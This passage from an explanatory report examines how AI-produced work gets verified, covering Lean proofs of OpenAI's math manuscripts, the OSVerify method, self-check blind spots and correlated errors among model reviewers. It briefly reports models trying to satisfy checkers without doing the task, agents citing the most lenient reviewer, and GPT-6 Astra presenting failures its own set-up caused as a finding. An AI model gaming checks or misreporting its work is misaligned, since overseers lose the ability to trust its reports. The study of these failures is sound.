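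If the shop produces ten times as many changes and adds the correlated reviewer, about five times as many errors will get through as before, even though each change is less likely to contain an uncaught error. Adding more models of the same kind will help less and less if the remaining errors are hard for all of them to catch. Cheap AI review can therefore shrink the Runaway Risk Zone, but moving many tasks out of it would take a cheap check of a different kind.

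### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has such a check, and it faced an unusually large test in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The company estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

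Part of the collection came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author states the theorem and writes a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the accepted rules and earlier results. Many of those earlier results are in Mathlib, a large shared library, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives as the main reason for choosing Lean. The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so it is an external check even when the producer wrote every line.

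About 45% of the papers OpenAI released came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers the day after their release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

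None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but all three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they count as a single failure. A single mistake landing at random would have fallen among the papers without code 55% of the time, which makes this weak evidence for Lean. The better argument is that Lean's kernel rejects steps that do not follow, and a sign error that breaks a proof leaves such a step.

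Some mathematical results are easy to check without any special software. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of four smaller ones (using positive whole numbers). In 1966 Lander and Parkin disproved it with one line:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, without trusting the two mathematicians or knowing how they found the numbers.

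A long proof in prose, by contrast, can be hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can produce correct proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that these proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, but dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

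Some counterexamples are harder to check than Euler's. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. Their proposed counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Confirming it means ruling out every smooth way of matching the space to the ordinary sphere, which nobody can do with a calculator. This is Wentworth's "all inputs" problem inside a single example, and the release included a Lean proof to settle it. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof's central theorem. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof covers one such space, while the six papers claim there are infinitely many. A reader can rely on Lean for the existence of one such space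 but needs some other reason to believe there are infinitely many.

Formal proofs used to take so much human labour that few research papers had them, but that is changing quickly. Taylor describes how AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean, and links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. OpenAI's Astra model solved ten long-open problems earlier in 2026, using no more than roughly $2,000 of tokens per problem, and then wrote the formal proofs, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, a proof checker can move a result from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone, because people no longer have to verify each step.

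### Correct checks of the wrong thing

People still have to check what the theorem states. A formal proof could correctly show that the shop's code refunds exactly the amount in the price field for every possible order, and the customer with the voucher would still get €100 back for a €70 coat.

The October manuscripts had a similar gap, this time between the Lean code and the papers. A user of the mathematics network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), drew attention to Xena's count of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only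 that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Xena recommends running a set of tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, but says nobody had yet applied them systematically to the OpenAI collection. Models sometimes try to satisfy a checker without doing the task. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, which can make a checker accept a false proof. Xena still considers Lean code an important signal.

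Reading a theorem and its definitions usually takes much less time than reading its proof, but the checker has to know the field and want to do the work. *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), by a mathematician, reports that a month after the release, most colleagues were in no particular rush to read the papers.

Speed also brings a risk. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A slightly wrong definition in a shared library could do this, because every later proof that uses it can pass the checker and still inherit the mistake.

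Software tests have the same weakness, and their expected results can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems that uses tests to decide whether a model's solution counts. OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require an exact error message that the problem never mentioned. A team that trusts these false alarms will pay people to repair code that already works.

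When the producer writes the tests, its misunderstanding can cause both kinds of error. If the refund agent had added a seventh test with a voucher, it would probably have expected a refund of €100. The test would have passed the faulty code and rejected a correct version. *LLM's Verification Problem* suggests that large numbers of model-written tests can verify bigger systems "to an extent". More tests do exercise more of the code, but they won't catch the voucher error if they all expect a refund of the list price.

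### Asking whether a named error is real

Much work has neither a proof checker nor a trustworthy test, and experts can read only a fraction of it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a way for AI to reduce the amount experts need to review. Their method, OSVerify, builds on the asymmetry that Wentworth's critic described. It searches for possible errors and judges each one separately, instead of asking whether the solution is right.

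In the first stage, a model checks the whole solution for errors, then splits it into two parts and checks each one, then splits those parts again and checks the smaller parts. It always has the full problem and solution, so it does not mistake missing context for a gap in the argument. This stage is meant to raise too many objections. In the second stage, the model takes one objection at a time and classifies the error as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each objection 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts is that objection's score. OSVerify rejects the solution if the highest score reaches a set threshold.

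OSVerify tries to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the right ones, such as 5%. Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification. Solutions that pass go to a human expert, so a pass means "worth reading", not "correct". The method suits research problems where correct solutions are rare and rejecting one would be a serious loss.

If a share p of all solutions is right, the number that experts must read for each right one they receive is:

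1 + (1 − p)(1 − share of wrong solutions rejected) / (p × share of right solutions kept)

If 5% of solutions are correct, experts without a filter read 20 for each correct one. A filter that keeps 95% of the correct solutions and rejects 58% of the wrong ones reduces that to about 9.4.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with known answers, which they withheld from the reviewing model. They deliberately used older, weaker models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably. For comparison, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times and rejected it if enough of the verdicts were negative. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and thresholds that rejected at most 5% of the right solutions, the shares of wrong solutions rejected were:

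| Problems | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have had 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than with voting, or 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the model to judge objections. More votes on the whole solution did not close the gap, because the benefit of extra votes levelled off. The same model did the reviewing in both cases, so the untrained method's gain came from changing what the model was asked, not from a more independent reviewer.

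The percentages are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results. A user has to set the threshold in advance, and may reject more correct solutions than intended or fewer wrong ones. At the strictest setting, where the threshold had to accept every correct solution on Putnam100, untrained OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b rejected no wrong solutions, while the trained version rejected 85.8%.

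Nie and colleagues also tried the method with stronger models on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after corrections. The method also found a mistake in a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed that mistake. The 12 rounds used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so using a reviewer from another developer had not been enough to catch it.

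These cases show that the method can find errors that other reviews miss, but not how many it misses itself. The second stage can judge only the objections that the first stage raises. On Hard2Verify, the untrained model already rejected nearly every wrong solution in which it had named a serious error. Most of the remaining 15% got through because it had never raised the right objection.

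## Experiments on models checking their own work

Early language models were poor at checking their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider an answer without outside feedback often made it worse. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) traced such failures to difficulty finding errors rather than fixing them. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and often correct themselves before they answer. The errors left for a later self-check are therefore ones the model has already missed at least once.

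### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to detect it, or because nothing prompts it to look. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. When a model's own answer gave 1 + 1 as 3, the model stopped without correcting it, but when the user's message contained the same error, the model replied that the answer was 2.

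Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (share put right when the error is the model's own) / (share put right when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%.

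Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89%. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of its own errors with reasoning off, 87% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84% with reasoning on. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

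The 64.5% does not estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in real work, because the tested models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved those errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. A fresh-context review similarly gives the model's output to a new session as outside input, so Tsui's result may help explain why Song could not establish that a fresh session beats a single self-check.

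### Leniency towards one's own errors

The most detailed evidence on how models judge their own mistakes comes from a study of medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about scans and tissue samples, such as which organ an image shows or which side a finding is on. A new session of the same model then judged whether each answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers as correct.

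A model might accept 71% of its own errors without favoring them. It might accept other models' errors at the same rate, or its errors might be so plausible that any reviewer would accept them. To separate these possibilities, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge every one, which gave 122,364 verdicts. They hid which model had written each answer and used a new session for each verdict.

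When every model reviews every model's work, including its own, a statistical model can estimate how much more lenient reviewers are toward their own errors, after accounting for how lenient each reviewer is in general and how easily each producer's errors pass. The researchers express this extra leniency as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so a reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. An own-error odds ratio of 3 would triple those odds to 4.5 for the reviewer's own errors, meaning it would accept about 82% of them. A ratio of 1 would mean no extra leniency.

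| Reviewer | Own-error odds ratio | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 60% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 93% |

All six models were more lenient towards their own errors, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The grid cannot show why. A model might recognise and favour its own wording, or it might misread the image the same way twice.

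The researchers tested the first explanation with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model favours its own answers only because of their style, it should favour them equally in both groups. The models favoured their own answers in both groups, but by an average of 7 percentage points more among the wrong ones. This average is unreliable because one model, Gemma-4-E4B, accounts for more than half of it, and the difference was negative or close to zero for three of the six models.

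The second explanation has better evidence. In new sessions, the same model answered 1,503 questions it had previously got wrong, without seeing its earlier answers. Of the new answers, 8% were right and 76% repeated the old error or were compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice will accept its first answer even without any bias towards its own work. Much of the own-error effect may therefore come from a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes.

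### A repair and what it costs

If hiding the old answer doesn't help, the reviewer needs a different question. Jin and colleagues propose a procedure called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that a plain self-check has accepted. Suppose the accepted answer places a mass in the left lung. A new session answers the original question without seeing that answer, and places the mass in the right lung. The model turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as which side the dense area is on. Another session answers this question from the image alone. The model then compares that observation with the two earlier answers, shown in random order. The original answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it.

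The same model performs every step, so the procedure needs no outside reviewer. The table shows averages over the six models and five datasets. The last column is calculated from the reported false acceptances and balanced accuracy.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 73% | 16% |
| Answer again without seeing the old answer, then compare | 90% | 5% |
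| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 59% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% |

These averages differ slightly from the paper's headline figures, which are 71% for plain self-checks and an improvement of 14.6 percentage points over the best earlier method. The improvement implied by the table is 19.4 points.

MirageCheck nearly halves false acceptances but more than doubles false alarms. About 41% of the models' answers were right, so at these rates 55% of the answers that pass a plain self-check would still be wrong, compared with 48% of those that pass MirageCheck. On the expert-level dataset, MedXpert-QA, none of the methods did much better than guessing. MirageCheck shows that a better question can help the same model check answers better, but these models' approval of a scan is still not reliable.

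The numbers are also a poor guide to how often a leading model would accept its own faulty refund code, because the six models are small and medical images seem especially hard for such models to check. In a side comparison of five models, false acceptances were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on everyday ones.

### Mild verdicts and self-preference

A self-review can be too lenient and still correctly favor rejection. Research & Development World describes a test in which AI agents carried out research projects and revised their papers after automated reviews. Over ten rounds on one paper, an agent reviewing its own work never recommended acceptance. It mostly chose "weak reject", while human experts rejected the work outright. If a reviewer is always one grade too lenient, users can correct for this by raising the pass mark. It is harder to correct for how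 the agents handled disagreement between several review tools, because they gave the most weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

In other studies, a model compares its own output with someone else's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models favor their own in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

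A model that prefers its own output is wrong only when the other output is better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of academic articles with well-paid experts' reviews, which journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons. The AI judge's preference would have been suspect on its own, since it might have favoured AI text because it was an AI itself, but the editors had no such reason.

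King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 articles from the journal *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. A model that always rated the AI review higher would often have been wrong in this comparison, though right in the study where the AI reviews were better.

A self-preference rate alone is therefore not very informative. Suppose a model compares its own reports with a person's in 100 cases, and independent judges find the model's report better in 70. If the model picks its own report 90 times, including all 70 of those, it chooses wrongly in 20 of the 30 cases where the person's report was better, even though its overall preference for itself seems only a little too high. That two-in-three error rate matters far more than the 90% when deciding whether a model may check its own work. The grid of medical answers avoids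 this problem because every answer in it was wrong, so every acceptance was an error.

### What repeating the same check can remove

Running a self-check several times is cheap, and it works well against random slips. Suppose a model misses 20% of errors in one check. If every error has the same 20% chance of getting through each time, three separate checks let only 0.8% of errors past. But the 20% could also consist mostly of stable blind spots. Suppose the model always misses 15% of errors, and misses one in 17 of the others by chance. A single check still misses 20%, but three checks miss 15%, and so would a hundred. In general:

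share of errors that survive k checks = b + (1 − b)·sᵏ

Here b is the share of errors in the blind spot, meaning those that every check misses, and s is the chance that one check misses any other error. A single measured miss rate is not enough to separate b from s. A company can estimate b by planting known errors, running the check several times in new sessions, and measuring the share of planted errors missed every time.

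This calculation assumes that one objection is enough to stop an output, so false alarms build up as they do in a panel. A majority vote avoids most of that build-up, but it still passes errors that the model consistently misses.

Agreement among repeated checks can also be misleading, since a less accurate set of checks can agree more often. In one of their experiments, Hu and colleagues called reviewers five times per item and accepted a verdict only if at least four calls agreed. When the calls' errors were mostly unrelated, at least four agreed on 59% of items, and 92% of the accepted verdicts were right. When the calls shared a cause of error, at least four agreed on 90% of items, but only 75% of the accepted verdicts were right.

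Consistency is also a poor sign of quality when choosing a model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. In others, it gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example qualified. Across 491 concepts, consistency varied widely, and scores on the original questions did not explain the variation.

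The researchers then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. A correlation across ten models does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it undermines the case for choosing the model that agrees with itself most often, because that model may also have the most stable misunderstandings.

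Repeated self-checking can lower accuracy when each verdict feeds into the next attempt. When Jin and colleagues had their six models answer, check and revise for five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. When MirageCheck replaced the plain self-check, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so better feedback prevented the decline but did not noticeably improve accuracy.

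Asking a model a new question about its work usually helps more than repeating the old one. OSVerify's advantage over repeated voting also came from changing the question. For the refund code, asking "is this correct?" ten times is likely to help less than asking once what happens to a customer who paid with a voucher, though someone has to think of that case first.

### The case for self-checking

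A weak self-check can still be worth running because it costs little. Suppose a check costs 5 cents, 10% of outputs are wrong, and the check catches 27% of the wrong ones, as the plain self-checks on medical images did. It then catches an error in 2.7% of outputs, so it saves money if each error it catches would have cost more than about $1.85.

False alarms raise the threshold sharply, to about $82 if the check also rejects 16% of correct outputs, as those models did, and a person spends $15 of working time on each false alarm. The shop should therefore not send every objection straight to a person. It could first have the agent back up each objection with a failing test, and drop any it cannot back up.

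The producer also has the full context. For the insurer's website, a self-check in the same conversation would have had the written plan and everything the agent had learned about the older system. That context also contains misunderstandings, but it helps such a self-check find a forgotten requirement or an unfinished step. A reviewer starting from nothing would need time to learn the requirements and steps.

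Tools make the biggest difference to self-checking, because the check does not have to depend on the model's opinion. If the refund agent compares last month's returns with the amounts the bank collected, the result comes from simple arithmetic, so the agent's leniency towards its own code matters much less.

A model that checks its work by running an experiment can still go wrong, because it decides what to run and what the results mean. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

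Setting the rule in advance leaves less to interpretation. The shop owner could require that no refund exceed the amount the bank collected for that item, and have the agent test this after every change on cases that include at least one voucher order. The agent would still be checking its own work, but a €100 refund on a €70 coat would fail the test.

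## How often different models make the same mistakes

A model that rechecks its own work keeps missing the same kinds of errors, so a second model helps only if it misses different ones. Studies seem to disagree about how often models make the same mistakes. In some, models from rival developers fail on many of the same items, while in one recent comparison three leading models shared only about a fifth of their errors. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things.

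### Matching wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and a test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For every pair of models on a leaderboard, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

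On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong picks would match a third of the time. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, most questions have ten options, and the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In the résumé test, the models' ratings tended to differ from a person's in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for models from different companies. That correlation is probably too high, because any quirk in the person's rating shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction.

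Random picking is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each, two models with nothing else in common will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. The reason for the match makes little difference to someone who needs a reviewer, because an error that both models make gets through either way.

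More recent results also show different models making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to some of those questions, but their answers to others varied.

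None of these figures is the rate at which a reviewer would pass wrong work. Suppose the reviewer solves the problem itself and accepts the producer's answer if the two match. Then, for a wrong answer:

chance of false acceptance = (chance the reviewer is also wrong) × (chance its wrong answer matches)

The share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts depends on how often it fails the questions that the producer failed, and how often its wrong answers then match the producer's. Kim and colleagues' 60% is only the second of these rates. If the reviewer fails half of the questions that the producer failed, and 60% of its answers to those match, it accepts 30% of the producer's wrong answers.

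Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes two models match, meaning that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base design raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

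### Similarity beyond accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If their errors are unrelated, two models with 90% accuracy will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy on half of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

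similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer, either because both are right or because both happen to pick the same wrong option. For two models with 80% accuracy and four options per question, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%. If they agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models whose probabilities slightly favor different options do not count as completely disagreeing.

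Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they compared each model only with models from other developers. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, but they did not establish what the main reason is.

Similarity also biases grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a grader accepts wrong answers it would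 have given itself and cannot credit right answers to questions it gets wrong. Barring a model from grading its own work therefore removes only part of the bias.

Differences between models are an advantage in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%, and it rose most where the two had been least alike at the start. The larger models had picked up some knowledge that only the smaller ones had. They could presumably pick up errors in the same way, which would make the smaller model a less independent reviewer of the larger one.

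### What a panel gains

If several models often make the same mistakes, their majority vote may be no more accurate than the best single model. Kohli had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. In a simulation of models with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

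All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent.

Kohli then tried to improve the result by giving some judges more weight, on this task and three others:

| Percentage right | Sentence pairs, set 1 | Sentence pairs, set 2 | Likelier explanation | Better of two replies |
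|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights inferred from the votes alone | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Weighting by error correlations helped on three tasks and hurt on the fourth, and the best judge still beat every scheme on three of the four. New weights cannot correct an item that every judge gets wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the first task raised the average error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. To use the best judge alone, someone first needs correct labels to find out which judge that is.

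The result was similar in the Colombian law study, where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting did not reliably pick the correct answer.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 21 judges at Amazon, made by combining seven models with three prompts each. The judges decided whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver". Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. An expert re-examined 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3% for unanimous verdicts.

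The scoring favoured the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues had accepted 89% of the reference labels after the panel agreed with those labels. Their audit suggests that about 2% of all items contain errors hidden in this way. Correcting for these errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge would overtake the panel only if it had disagreed with the majority and been right on about three quarters of the hidden errors, which seems unlikely. The panel's advantage is therefore probably real, though smaller than the published 3 points.

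The two panels were equivalent to almost the same number of independent votes, yet one clearly beat its best member and the other barely did. The effective number of votes therefore does not determine how often the majority is right. The correlations used to calculate it can also understate how often every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of voting or choosing among these models can get those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction.

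### Whether another developer helps

Several of these studies compared closely related reviewers with more distant ones. The last column of the table shows what share of one reviewer's misses a second would catch, given the studies' correlations and assuming each reviewer misses 20% of errors.

| Comparison | Correlation, closer pairs | Correlation, more distant pairs | Marginal catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
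| Scarinci and colleagues: one model with different prompts, or models from different developers | 0.53 | 0.34 | 38% → 53% |
| Chen, mixed questions: same or different family | 0.53 | 0.46 | 38% → 43% |
| Kohli, first task: same or different family | 0.44 | 0.39 | 45% → 49% |

Scarinci and colleagues used only one model from each developer, so the pairs they call "within-family" are a single model answering under different prompts. Their result is therefore the most useful one for choosing between a self-check and cross-model review. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average. Adding two more prompts for the same model raised this to 89.9%, and adding two other developers' models instead raised it to 91.8%.

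Switching from a sibling model to another developer's model brings a smaller gain. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16. The choice between two outside models can therefore matter far more than the choice between an outside model and a sibling.

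Lower error correlation does not guarantee fewer shared misses either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They trained a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

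This follows from the formula for joint misses. Independent errors would have produced about half of the shared false acceptances anyway, and lowering the correlation doesn't prevent those. Some of the models from other families were also less accurate, which offset part of the gain. Models' written verdicts may behave somewhat differently, but the same formula applies, so a reviewer's own miss rate matters at least as much as who built it.

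### Why the published figures differ

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for cross-model review. They gave models a long research report, or the full record of a coding agent's work, and asked whether it met one requirement. People had labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that strong reviewers are not interchangeable.

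An overlap of 16% and Kim and colleagues' 60% can describe the same pair of models. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. They both get 40 of the same questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40, or 60%.

| Measure | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 60% |
| Error correlation (Kohli, Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.33 |
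| Similarity beyond chance (Goel and colleagues, without probabilities) | 0.27 |
| Shared errors as a share of all questions that either got wrong | 25% |
| First model's wrong answers that the second would also give | 24% |

If Peng and colleagues' overlap is the share of errors in the fourth row, their results correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.22 for research reports and 0.24 for coding. Unrelated errors would have overlapped by about 4% and 7%, respectively. If overlap instead means the share of one model's errors that another also makes, the correlations are closer to 0.09. Either way, the leading models' errors in this study were less correlated than those of Kohli's judges.

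The tasks probably account for some of the remaining difference. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements and gave the models all the evidence they needed, so many of the errors came from misreading long material. People often disagreed about Kohli's items, where an "error" is a verdict that differs from the most common human label. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of pairs with the most human disagreement. Across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Nine models that choose the same defensible minority reading don't necessarily share a blind spot.

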